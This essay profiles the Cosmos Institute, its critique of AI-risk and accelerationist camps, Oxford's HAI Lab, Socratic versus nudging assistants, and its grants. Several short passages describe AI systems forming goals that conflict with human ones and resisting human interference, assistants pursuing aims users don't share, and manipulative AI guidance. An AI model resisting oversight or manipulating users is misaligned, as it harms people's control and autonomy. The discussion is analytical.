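# The Cosmos Institute and its program for turning philosophy into AI software

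## The founding in 2024 and the case against both AI camps

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, that funds research, software and teaching on how artificial intelligence affects people's freedom and judgment. The technology entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded it in 2024. The institute uses small grants, fellowships and a lab at the University of Oxford to support people who want to build AI that strengthens its users' ability to reason and run their own lives. McCord describes its position as a "third way" between those who fear that AI will destroy humanity and those who want to build it as fast as possible. He published the argument for that position before launching the institute later the same year.

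McCord came to philosophy late. After MIT he served as a US Navy submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater. He worked on AI for the Defense Department and was founding chief executive of two AI startups. According to *Brendan McCord*, a profile by the Mercatus Center, a research center on whose board he sits, the startups sold for $400 million and he was the author of the department's first AI strategy. Brookings lists him as "an author" of the strategy, so he may well have had co-authors. He turned to philosophy after the sale of the companies and the birth of his second child. In McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), a podcast interview at Oxford, he recalls trying to write down what he believed and finding that he had only a superficial grasp of it. He began reading for three or four hours a night, starting with the Greeks.

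### The two camps

People in the first camp worry about existential risk, meaning a risk that could kill all humans or permanently ruin their future. They argue, roughly, that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems share human goals. A very capable system with conflicting goals, they say, would have a reason to stop humans from interfering with it and would probably be able to. Philosophers dispute each step. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "alignment survival story" for the case in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because people succeed in giving it human values. They doubt that this story is plausible, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours.

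Many who work on this problem call their field AI safety. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation and has funded much of the work on AI risk.

Accelerationists believe people should speed up technological progress, including in AI. Their online wing calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". McCord considers their chief spokesman to be Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wrote a manifesto for "techno-optimism".

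### The essay of 2024

In the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, McCord renames the first camp "existential pessimism" and begins with its funding. He and several helpers had mapped the schools of thought about AI and measured the influence of each in dollars. The pessimists were well ahead, with $883 million over ten years, a figure he later raised to about $1.5 billion to include gifts missing from the first count. The money is evidence of the camp's influence, but it doesn't show that the camp is wrong. McCord's complaint is about the imbalance. He repeated it in 2025, when he told Green that far too little philanthropy goes to the question of how humans can flourish alongside AI.

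He then splits the pessimists into three overlapping schools. The rationalists gathered around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and McCord objects to their idea of reason. As he describes it, a rationalist assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and ranks outcomes by a measure of value. He calls this "very myopic" and says that Plato, Aristotle and Kant would have found it alien. He doesn't spell out why, but presumably he means that the rationalist takes the measure of value as given, while the older philosophers expected people to use reason to work out what is worth wanting.

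McCord disagrees with the longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, about which risks deserve attention and who should hold power over AI. Their leading thinker is Nick Bostrom, then an Oxford professor, who argued that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paper clips out of everything in reach. McCord thinks that focusing on such extreme cases distracts people from nearer harms, such as propaganda, the loss of white-collar jobs, and loneliness amid round-the-clock entertainment. He also reads Bostrom as recommending a single worldwide authority to keep AI in check. Even if that worked, he says, people could become so comfortably looked after that they had no more use for their freedom. He takes this fear from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who warned that citizens might welcome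 a mild, all-providing state that relieved them of the trouble of thinking.

The charge against effective altruism is partly mathematical. An expected loss is the probability of a bad event multiplied by how bad it would be. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is then exactly as bad as a 50 percent chance, and almost any sacrifice to reduce it looks justified. Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in the seventeenth century when he argued that even a slim chance of infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. McCord is right that nobody should set policy this way, but that doesn't show that anybody does.

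McCord also objects that effective altruists treat all goods as exchangeable. If reason forbids us to favor people who are near to us, he asks, why should it let the amount of suffering count for more than the kind? He holds that love of family, courage in war and religious devotion have no common measure. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay replied that more suffering is plainly worse than less, and that with limited resources everyone makes such trade-offs, including those who refuse to think about them. That seems a fair answer to the question about amounts, but it does less to show that the goods McCord lists can be measured against each other.

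McCord is friendlier to the accelerationists, at first. He likes their gratitude for the achievements of science and capitalism, and he shares the idea they borrow from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people trading in a market use scattered knowledge no planner could collect. But classical liberals such as Locke and Montesquieu also thought that progress needed individual rights and limited government to guide it, and they had a definite view of the person who held those rights. McCord argues that the accelerationists keep the market but drop this view of the person. Some regard humans as a by-product of thermodynamics whose job may be to hand over to something better. Others, including Andreessen, see AI as a tool for satisfying human wants.

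McCord presents accelerationists with a dilemma. If AI is a tool, somebody must decide what to use it for, and building it faster doesn't settle that. If AI is instead the next stage of some natural process of optimization, humans have nothing left to decide. This argument works well against Andreessen, who wants AI to serve people. It is weaker against an accelerationist who is content for humans to have no say. To answer that person, McCord needs the premise that individual human beings matter in their own right, which he asserts in the essay without much argument.

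He agrees with the accelerationists that the future is open and that AI could make people safer, richer and better able to think for themselves. He shares the pessimists' concern about catastrophe but refuses to make it his only concern. He uses two Greek words for order to explain his disagreement with the safety camp's plans: *taxis*, which someone designs from above, and *kosmos*, which grows from below. He distrusts *taxis* even when its purpose is safety, citing a world-state as an example of a remedy to be wary of, and prefers gradual, decentralized reform. He wants reason to "act as an umpire" among the competing views of technology.

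### The missing argument about extinction

McCord also posted the institute's launch announcement on LessWrong, a forum where rationalists hold many of their debates. A user named RobertM replied with a long criticism of the earlier essay. He mainly objected that McCord treats each camp as a mood one could adopt, recommends a mood in the middle, and never addresses the reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone.

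RobertM says nobody serious rests the case for AI safety on the infinite-loss argument. He has never met anyone working on the problem who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent, and most of those he knows put it between 5 and 99.5 percent. Those estimates come from beliefs about how capable future systems will be and what motives they will have if companies keep building them as they do now. The case for concern doesn't require an infinite loss. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of 400 million lives, which is finite but large enough to worry about. Rejecting that conclusion requires arguing that 5 percent is much too high, and McCord's essay contains no such argument. RobertM's range is only one man's impression of his colleagues and is weak evidence of the true probability. But it is better evidence of what the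 safety camp believes than McCord's equation, for which McCord cites nobody.

RobertM is also plainly correct that neglecting loneliness and propaganda would not make longtermists wrong about extinction. His claim that the typical longtermist in the field has thought about those harms more than 99 percent of the population has is harder to check. He finds it baffling that McCord accuses effective altruists of putting questions about ultimate ends beyond rational inquiry, since arguing about ends is most of what the movement's philosophers do. His best point, after the one about probabilities, is that McCord's appeal to humility also undermines McCord's own forecasts. McCord argues against dwelling on catastrophe because human reason is too limited to foresee the long-term effects of technology, yet he recommends his own path because he expects it to turn out better than the others.

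A second LessWrong commenter agreed with much of this and asked McCord to pick particular arguments by safety researchers and say where they fail. On the institute's site, another reader said McCord had failed an "ideological Turing test", meaning that he could not state his opponents' view in a form they would accept as theirs. The same reader accused him of equating effective altruism with e/acc, but that accusation is unfair because he criticizes both on different grounds.

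McCord could reply by objecting to the remedy without disputing the size of the risk. Someone could accept a 5 percent chance of extinction and still refuse to hand control of AI to a world authority, because such an authority would itself be dangerous and hard to remove. McCord comes close to this argument in *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness?*, a debate with Trout at Skidmore College, where he cites China as a country in which the pursuit of safety and social control leaves citizens dependent on a central power. In the launch announcement, he also rejects a pause in AI development as unwise and impossible in an open society, and asks readers to imagine the loss if humanity had paused before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison is weak because people who want a pause think an AI system could pursue goals of its own, which a theory of evolution cannot do.

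The underlying disagreement is probably over trial and error. McCord wants reforms that "preserve our ability to learn as we go". That is good advice when people survive a mistake and can correct it. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, which is why the safety camp treats extinction differently from the ordinary harms of technology. McCord's essay does not address this difference. In the LessWrong thread, he thanked another commenter for a suggestion but did not answer RobertM's criticism. The institute did not publish an essay on P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will destroy humanity, until 2026.

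### Snell and the umpire

In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, published in The New Atlantis in fall 2024, R. J. Snell defends neither camp. He welcomes McCord's search for a sober middle path but objects to making reason the umpire. Snell argues that judging whether a technology helps or harms people requires a view of what is good for them, and that any such view with real content will be unacceptable to somebody. He concludes that no neutral procedure can settle the dispute between doom and boom. In his view, McCord's reason is such a procedure, able to find contradictions and match means to ends but unable to choose the ends.

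Snell criticizes the reading list almost as harshly. He argues that the great books contradict one another, and that a reader without a tradition in which to weigh their claims may become a relativist as easily as become wise. His argument draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that ethics once had three parts: people as they are, people as they could be if they fulfilled their purpose, and the rules for getting from one to the other. In MacIntyre's account, Enlightenment thinkers discarded the purpose and then could not say what the rules were for. Snell wants McCord to go back to Aristotle, who held that human beings have a *telos*, a natural end. He concedes that this is one tradition among several and that many people will reject it.

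McCord had accused the rationalists of holding a narrow idea of reason, one that is good at calculation but does not address what is worth pursuing, and Snell makes nearly the same accusation against McCord.

McCord gives his best answer in *Tool or Tyrant*, a talk on Aristotle at an event that Stanford and Oxford scholars held at the site of Aristotle's school in Athens. There he commits himself to an account of the good. We want some goods for their own sake, including the activities that exercise our social, rational, poetic and bodily powers. Other goods are useful for getting these, and he puts technology among them, calling it "equipment for flourishing". No machine can give anyone the first kind of good, because it consists in doing the activity oneself. He thinks this account does not require believing that nature has assigned humans a purpose, because it can start from what people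 already choose for its own sake in ordinary life. In the talk with Green, he adds that love, family, creative work and the search for wisdom come only through a person's own striving, so the capacity to direct oneself is part of what makes the other goods worth having.

That is a fairly definite view of human ends. Snell's charge of emptiness is fair to the essay but too strong for McCord's writing as a whole. McCord still leaves open how to rank those ends. He says in the same talk that every tool involves a loss, and he counts even the automatic toilet flusher as the loss of a tiny act of virtue. Presumably he would keep the flusher, but he doesn't say how he would decide, and the tradeoffs with AI will be harder. Bernhardt Trout, the MIT chemical engineer who debated him at Skidmore, raised the same problem from an Aristotelian position. He argued that equipment meets only our most basic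 needs, and that AI that works exactly as intended could supply plenty of it while people lost the use of their minds. McCord also wants Aristotle and liberalism to correct each other, and he thinks Aristotle understood too little about markets. Snell could ask which of the two should prevail when they conflict.

By 2026 McCord had a second defense. Answering readers' questions for the Cosmos Institute, he argued that autonomy is more than one value among many, because a moral code has a legitimate claim on a person only if that person can truly endorse it, and endorsing it takes the capacity to reflect and judge. Even a utilitarian, who would subordinate individual judgment to total welfare, has to use that judgment to become a utilitarian. The institute therefore has no final doctrine to impose and defends the conditions under which people can hold any doctrine sincerely. The argument shows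 that people need some autonomy to commit themselves to anything, but not how much they need afterwards. McCord himself raises the case of a believer who freely chooses to submit to divine command. That believer has met McCord's condition and may then defer for life. The same would seem to hold for someone who, after careful thought, decides to let an AI system make his decisions.

### The launch in September 2024

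The institute opened to the public that September. Coverage emphasized one of its founding fellows, as in the headline of Wiggers (2024), *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark*. Anthropic is a leading AI company, so McCord had at least one ally who helped build the systems he hoped to change.

The Cosmos Institute announcement names three "pillars" and links each to a philosopher. McCord takes the first, reason, from John Stuart Mill, who defended free debate as the way to truth. He hopes AI will bring more minds into the argument, but fears it will become an "autocomplete for life" that gives people answers they no longer bother to look for. (In later writing he calls this pillar truth-seeking.) Decentralization comes from Tocqueville, who thought American democracy depended on the associations citizens formed for themselves. AI could help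 people organize in that way, but McCord sees the technology and its governance drifting toward concentrated power. He traces autonomy to Aristotle and defines it as both freedom from outside control and the inner ability to govern one's own life, which weakens if people let machines deliberate for them. The announcement counts new rules written out of fear about AI safety among the outside threats, which makes opposition to the first camp part of the program.

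McCord compares his project to the work of the American founders. They had a "philosophy-to-law pipeline", he says, and turned abstract principles into a legal order that still stands. He thinks the present age needs "philosophy-to-code", which means turning a philosophical idea such as autonomy into working software or AI design. Oxford used the phrase in its own announcement, *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. The comparison is a little generous to programmers, because the founders had to win ratification state by state and left a procedure for amendment, while a developer can write a theory of autonomy into a popular AI system without anyone's vote. This is awkward for an institute that counts decentralization among its first principles. The announcement addresses the problem only partly, by promising that the Oxford software will be open source so that others can inspect and change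 it.

McCord announced four initiatives. The Human-Centered AI Lab, or HAI Lab, would bring philosophers and AI practitioners together under Philipp Koralus, an Oxford philosopher who studies human reasoning. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) says the institute funds the lab. The Cosmos Fellowship would support people skilled in both AI and philosophy while they worked at Oxford or another host institution. Cosmos Ventures, later renamed Cosmos Grants, would give small sums with little paperwork to people building prototypes. It was modeled on a program run by the economist Tyler Cowen, another founding fellow. The education program would offer seminars, reading groups and public debates, including an Oxford course in which students read classic texts and hear from AI researchers.

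## The Oxford lab and the attempt to build AI that questions instead of steering

The HAI Lab opened in September 2024 inside Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Koralus was also the first to hold the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI. In the University of Oxford announcement, McCord says his institute endowed the chair. Green says in the McCord and Green interview that McCord has also contributed his own money. The HAI Lab website lists fifteen people, eight of them Cosmos Fellows. The lab therefore depends heavily on a funder that has taken a side in the debates the lab studies, though the lab's main experimental paper discloses the funding.

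The lab's stated mission is philosophy-to-code, with a focus on reason, agency, autonomy and decentralization. It calls its approach "human-centered", meaning that AI should enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it, and that building such AI requires understanding how people think. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* adds that the work needs a "philosopher-builder", an excellent engineer who can also reason about the values behind a design. As precedents, the lab cites Bertrand Russell's work on mathematical knowledge, which eventually led to Turing's universal computer, and Michael Bratman's work on practical reason, which influenced the design of software agents. Neither philosopher set out to produce software, so these examples don't show whether a lab can do this on purpose.

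### Overwhelmed or steered

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, sets out the problem the lab wants to solve. He distinguishes agency, the capacity to act effectively on one's choices, from autonomy, the ownership of one's judgments. Modern life keeps adding decisions, and AI will add more. People who refuse AI's help may be unable to cope, especially when they compete with others who accept it. But the priorities behind the choices of those who accept it may no longer be their own. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life", the phrase McCord used at the launch.

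One possible solution is to let AI steer people toward what is good for them while leaving them free to refuse. This extends the idea of a nudge, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick a given option but can still choose another. For example, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. The best-known defender of nudging is Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler. Sunstein argues that every choice has to be presented in some way, so nudging is inevitable and objecting to it in general is pointless.

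Koralus thinks this argument uses the word too broadly. Sunstein counts even a hill or a romantic moon as "choice architecture", and by that standard, Koralus says, the uncharted Amazon is garden architecture. Unlike a hill, a government can design a choice. Koralus also doubts that framing effects are as common as popular books suggest, and cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. But nudges that barely work are not much of a threat to autonomy, so his own argument depends on AI making them stronger.

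Koralus's deeper objection concerns learning. In science and markets, people try things, see what happens and adjust, without anyone deciding the result in advance. He thinks this ability to adjust matters more than any particular result: "The seed corn counts for more than the harvest." For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a final-salary pension and did well without thinking about it. When pensions changed, not thinking about them became costly. Automatic enrollment in an index fund may repair the damage, but it leaves people no better prepared for the next change.

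AI would make this worse. If everyone receives a different nudge, people have no common experience to complain about, and the public can't easily hold the designers to account. An assistant with a fixed model of the world would also hide the options that might have shown the model to be wrong. And because people partly discover their values by making decisions, the assistant could shape the standards they later use to judge it. Koralus adds that centrally set criteria are open to manipulation, and that agencies already sell services for getting clients into ChatGPT's answers.

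Koralus asks who would freely buy an AI agent that confronted them with gruesome warnings about soda, and concludes that many personalized nudges make sense only under central control. This conclusion seems hasty, since people pay for personal trainers and for software that locks them out of distracting websites. Some would buy a nudging agent, and his complaints about central control would then have less force.

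### The philosophy tutor

Koralus looks for an outside influence that can change a person's mind and leave the new view fully theirs. He finds only one general model, philosophical conversation, and contrasts it with rhetoric, which changes minds for some practical purpose whether or not the result is true. For example, suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks you about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon. Prompted by this question, most people judge for themselves that the person doesn't know the time, and give up the definition.

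He calls the goal of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if it would survive any of an appropriate range of questions, even if nobody asks them all. For example, if you have stocked your fridge sensibly, whatever you choose from it will probably stand up to reflection. Not every question counts. A scientist need not rule out an evil demon before trusting an instrument, and a guest at a pleasant dinner need not wonder whether there is a better one elsewhere.

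Koralus uses the term "inquiry complex" for the structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a person must face on some subject. A good philosophy tutor makes sure students face these questions but lets them reach their own answers. The tutor and student may end up disagreeing, both with defensible views. Koralus wants AI agents to do the same for people making ordinary decisions.

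The paper proposes eight design features. The system should help its user reach equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible, using inquiry complexes from communities the user has chosen. It should be private enough to protect freedom of thought, secure against tampering, and under the user's control, so that no company or government can quietly change it. It should learn from users and other systems with permission, compete in an open marketplace of agents and inquiry complexes, and be modular so that users can add improvements. Only the first two features concern questioning, and the other six would suit an assistant that nudges its users just as well. The marketplace is also a risk, because the recommender systems that Koralus regards as automated rhetoric won their users in a market too.

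### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) agrees that mass nudging often misses its target. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. He proposes AI "choice engines", which use information about a person's situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. Such an engine could correct for "present bias", the tendency to give too little weight to the future. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. He acknowledges other research in which buyers considered fuel economy carefully.

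A choice engine can offer a menu, put extra clicks in the way of bad options, or forbid them. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things. He also wants legal safeguards against manipulative engines. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques.

Suppose a woman is about to buy a gasoline car because a similar hybrid costs $800 more. The hybrid would save a typical driver $8,000 in fuel over ten years. (The amounts are Sunstein's.) A nudging assistant labels the hybrid "Best For You" and moves the gasoline car to a second screen. If she picks the gasoline car anyway, the assistant asks whether she is sure. She probably buys the hybrid and saves money overall.

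A questioning assistant would ask how much she drives, how long she expects to keep the car and whether she has thought about fuel. If she forgot about fuel, she may switch to the hybrid for a reason she can now explain. If she drives only at weekends, she may find that the savings are much smaller for her and keep to her first choice. A well-made choice engine would also ask about her driving, but it would use her answers to produce a recommendation, while the questioning assistant would leave her to work out the choice herself. That takes her time, and for a cheaper purchase she might reasonably prefer to be told what to buy.

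### McCord's reply

Sunstein restated his case in February 2026 in *Liberal AI*, a paper prepared for a lecture at Oxford. He says in the abstract that choice engines can preserve autonomy, respect dignity and help people overcome their biases. McCord answered the same month in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, where he writes that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works".

According to McCord, Sunstein reads Mill as defending free choice because people know their own circumstances best. That defense weakens if AI comes to know those circumstances better than they do. McCord replies that Mill also defended free choice because judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. A buyer who accepts the engine's recommendation gets a good car but doesn't practice choosing. Doing this once does her no harm, but if she hands over every important decision for ten years, she may lose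 the ability to choose well among the options she still has. McCord makes a similar point about Hayek, who thought that much useful knowledge arises only as people act and live with the consequences.

He also asks who decides what counts as a bias. Sunstein's engines steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. But a preference for spending now could be a failure of self-control or a considered view of life, and the engine has to treat it as one or the other. As the user follows its advice, her preferences move toward its model of her, and she experiences the change as self-improvement. McCord calls this "constitutional drift". This argument is stronger than the one comparing judgment to a muscle, since it would apply even if her judgment stayed sharp. Sunstein partly answers it by imagining engines that let users say what they care about and show how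 the ranking changes, but somebody would still have to choose the defaults.

The evidence in McCord's essay is mostly about skills. He cites a study in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. In another study he cites, experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI while believing they were faster. Neither study followed people who used AI to make personal decisions over many years. McCord also told Green that he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, because his concern is to protect deliberation about ends. By that standard, he might let the engine compare fuel costs, provided the buyer decided how much money mattered to her.

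### Whether questions steer

The car buyer's questioning assistant has to choose what to ask. If it brings up fuel but never crash safety or legroom, she will probably buy the hybrid and believe the decision was entirely hers. That could make the assistant harder to resist than a "Best For You" label, because the label looks like advice.

Koralus recognizes that questions can be used to manipulate people. In one of his examples, a man in a hurry means to order fish and vegetables for dinner, but the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. Koralus argues that the questioner must be aiming at the truth. He repeated this in a January 2026 lecture, published as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI* (2026), saying that only the aim of the conversation, and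 no fixed sequence of questions, separates the philosopher from the sophist. He then suggested that AI may need a good deal of autonomy, because something without autonomy cannot seek the truth.

The practical problem with this answer is that a user cannot tell an honest assistant from a manipulative one by reading the conversation if both can ask exactly the same questions. She has to rely on who built the system, who controls it and whether outsiders can inspect it. Sunstein's engines need much the same safeguards. Giving the assistant more autonomy would also give it more room to pursue aims its user doesn't share. Koralus raises the idea of greater autonomy as a question and doesn't say how anyone would check the system's aims.

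Nudging and tutoring still differ in degree. A nudge succeeds when the person picks the intended option, whereas a tutor can succeed with a student who disagrees. McCord told Green that paths converge under nudging and spread out under an inquiry complex. Researchers could test this by comparing how much people's decisions vary after using each kind of assistant, and how well people can defend those decisions.

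The evidence on whether questioning changes minds is mixed. Koralus points to a study in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but trying to reduce a particular belief is persuasion, not open-ended questioning. Hansen, Francis and Greening, in *Socratic Questionnaires*, let people reflect on philosophical scenarios and revise their answers in conversation. In three experiments, they found no consistent difference between these answers and those people gave in an ordinary survey. A skilled tutor might change more minds. If not, a questioning AI would help people less than Koralus hopes, though it would also steer them less than its critics fear.

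### A theory of fallacies as software

Before the lab existed, Koralus and the linguist Salvador Mascarenhas developed the erotetic theory of reasoning, a formal account of human thought. According to the theory, people treat new information as raising questions, which they then try to settle. This usually works, but people make predictable mistakes when they settle a question too soon.

A card problem shows the theory's predictions most clearly. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In one experiment, 60 percent of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and Bill a jack, while Sally has a king and Mary has no ace.

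On Koralus's account, people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two possibilities is real. The second statement mentions a king, and so does the possibility involving Mary. People take this match as an answer, drop the possibility involving John, and conclude that Mary has an ace. They could correct the mistake by asking whether John might have the queen even though Sally has a king. Koralus has proved that, in his formal system, a reasoner who asks enough questions of the right kind will meet the standards of classical logic.

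This links the theory to the proposed assistant, since both rely on further questions to undo a hasty conclusion. But the proof doesn't cover a busy person who answers three or four questions from an app. The theory also gives a reason to worry about steering. As Koralus and Wang-Maścianica explain in *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), the theory correctly predicts that people fall for such fallacies less often when they hear the statements in reverse order, because a statement can't answer a question that hasn't been raised yet. If the order of two statements can change what people conclude, the order of an assistant's questions probably can too.

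The lab has implemented the theory in PyETR, an open-source software package written in Python. The user writes each statement as a "view", roughly a set of alternative possibilities, and the program calculates what the theory predicts people will conclude. For the card problem, it returns the mistaken answer that Mary has an ace. Version 1.0.0 came out on April 28, 2025, according to piwheels' *pyetr* (2025). HAI Lab's *Credits and Copyright* lists the Cosmos Institute, the Laces Trust and Oxford's John Fell Fund among the funders.

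### Testing language models for human mistakes

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues used PyETR to test whether language models make the mistakes the theory predicts for people. Koralus was one of the five researchers, and two of the others held Cosmos Fellowships during the project. The team used the software to generate 400 problems in which the theory predicts a fallacy, and dropped 17 that failed a check. To keep models from relying on remembered examples, they set the remaining 383 in unfamiliar stories, such as one about an alchemist studying "cosmic dust". They ended each prompt by asking what, if anything, followed, and warned the models that perhaps nothing did.

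The researchers gave the problems to 38 models. Another model, which was not given the original statements, translated each answer into formal notation. One program then checked whether the answer was logically valid, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicted it. Their main measure was the share of a model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy.

That share tended to be higher for models that scored higher on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.027), which accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks. Models answered 40.6 percent of the problems correctly on average, with a range of 18.6 to 91.7 percent, and their accuracy was unrelated to their Arena scores. Reversing the order of the statements turned between 20 and 88 percent of a model's fallacies into correct answers, a statistically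 significant effect for 27 of the 38 models.

Richardson and colleagues published the study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. They say it shows a correlation and does not establish that models and people reason by the same process. Stronger models might, for instance, have learned from more examples of faulty human reasoning. The researchers did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" here means "predicted by the theory". The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and the trend may not hold for the much stronger ones released since.

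This study provides no evidence that the lab's designs protect autonomy, because no one in it used AI to make a decision. But it does suggest a difficulty for them. A Socratic assistant is useful when it raises a possibility its user has overlooked, and it may fail to do this if models tend to overlook the same possibilities as people.

Koralus has become cautious about how much such theories can contribute to building AI. In the January 2026 lecture he said that engineers now make capable systems without relying on logic, probability theory or cognitive science. This fits poorly with the lab's view that human-centered AI must be based on an understanding of human intelligence. *NeuReasoner* (2026) does use the erotetic theory, along with ideas from neuroscience, to design a reasoning system. But its purpose is to improve the machine's reasoning, and it does not establish how such a system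 affects the user's reasoning.

### Software for the user

Two of the lab's other tools come closer to the 2025 proposal. HAI Lab's *Writing Anima* describes an open-source editor that criticizes a draft from the point of view of a chosen author, such as a philosopher. The user uploads texts by that author, and the program leaves comments in the margin, but the user still has to do the rewriting. The program can run on a powerful enough computer without sending anything to an outside company, which provides some of the privacy and control Koralus asked for.

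Inquiry Chat is a more direct attempt to automate the tutor. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes it as working from an "inquiry shard", a graph of linked questions with background material for each. An AI system takes the user through the questions by text or voice and tracks progress toward erotetic equilibrium. The release includes instructions for building a handheld voice device and making new shards from other books. The lab calls Inquiry Chat a first proof of concept and gives no results from users.

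The two shards supplied with it come from Mill's *On Liberty*. In Koralus's paper, an inquiry complex reflects what a whole community of truth-seekers, including people who disagree, thinks a person should consider. But Mill wrote his book to defend a position, so a user who starts there will meet the questions Mill thought important and may need a shard from one of his opponents to find out what he left out.

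## What the grants and fellowships have paid for

Cosmos Grants bring many more people into philosophy-to-code work than the Oxford lab could employ. A grantee usually receives between $1,000 and $10,000 and has 90 days to build a working prototype. The institute modeled the grants on Cowen's Emergent Ventures. Its *Cosmos Grants are back!*, the call for applications that closed in July 2026, requires no credentials and promises a decision in about four weeks. The institute wants to fund projects that move too fast for traditional research funders and don't suit an AI company's commercial plans.

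Ten thousand dollars buys a few weeks of an engineer's time or one decent-sized online experiment. Many projects this small can fail without wasting much money, but the successes have to be weighed against the number of projects funded.

### From essays to software

Many of the early grantees had no plans to write software. The institute presented its first 19 projects in *Announcing Cosmos Grants* in fall 2024, and about half of them were essays, lectures, interviews or seminars. One grantee, Jason Crawford, was writing *The Techno-humanist Manifesto*, and two artists were building a game in which players grow real organisms.

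Cosmos Institute's *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* lists 25 grantees, including more researchers and toolmakers. Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, wanted to build infrastructure for AI agents that would counter the power of big platform companies. Caitlin Morris of the MIT Media Lab was designing AI systems to help online learners form social connections. Ari Schulman, editor of The New Atlantis, received money for essays on human agency, although his magazine had published Snell's criticism of McCord that fall.

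In May 2025 the institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, offered $1 million for open-source AI that supports truth-seeking. The partners didn't announce how much of this was cash and how much was computing credits from Prime Intellect, a platform for decentralized AI development. FIRE (2025) warned that AI could become a "shadow censor", with hidden ranking rules that bury dissent and flattering chatbots that leave people too comfortable to ask why. It suggested projects such as an AI that challenges the user's assumptions and a tamper-proof record of every answer a model gives.

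Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists 27 projects, which the partners chose from hundreds of applications. Nada Amin, a Harvard computer scientist, was building a tool to find gaps in arguments and suggest repairs. Bob Devereux was setting up a debating tournament for language models, with people as judges. Other winners proposed work that an AI safety funder might also have supported, such as Kunvar Thaman's benchmark for catching AI agents that cheat or deceive.

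The institute made 15 other awards at about the same time, bringing the month's total to more than 40, according to its *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025). By the next round, which it announced in *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, it had backed more than 100 projects since the launch.

### The 80 projects of 2026

The 2026 call produced the largest cohort so far. The Cosmos Institute placed 40 projects in an autonomy track and 33 in the truth-seeking track with FIRE, and chose another seven from people who had attended a seminar at Oxford. A few projects serve decentralization, which has no track of its own. Branton DeMoss and Simon Bührer, for example, are compressing neural networks so that people can run AI on their own hardware.

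Many grantees are testing models. Nathan Davies and Ben Breen are making an exam from what people wrote about machines and autonomy before 1940. Junior Okoroafor's benchmark checks whether an AI system respects its users' higher-order preferences, their preferences about what to want. A person may keep asking for gossip while wishing to care about it less. Nick Meyer is testing whether AI agents can tell a decision about values from an operational one.

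Others are building tools that make the user do some of the thinking. David Hurley's Viva questions people aloud and has them defend their ideas. Kristine Pashin's lab notebook asks scientists for their judgment before it offers an AI interpretation. Nayel Kaddar is applying Koralus's "philosophic turn" to medicine with a Socratic system for bringing a patient's values into clinical decisions.

Several tools trace evidence. Sergey Shkolnikov's Sextant sorts claims into those that several sources confirm, those that sources disagree about, and those that only one source makes. Arjun Raj is mapping contested evidence in science. Tewodros Berhanu's verifiable ledger tracks how AI answers change over time and closely resembles the tamper-proof record that FIRE suggested the year before.

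Fewer projects concern group deliberation. Alex Stojanovic is having AI delegates negotiate how to spend a real fund, to see how deliberation shapes judgment. Hazel Kim is checking whether panels of debating AI models contain any moral diversity, and Victor Karl Magnússon is studying how AI-led discussion changes people's preferences.

Judging by the institute's one-line descriptions, only about a dozen of the 80 projects aimed to measure an effect on people. That is understandable for a 90-day grant, since habits of judgment change slowly. But the institute could fund tools like these for years without learning whether they make anyone more autonomous.

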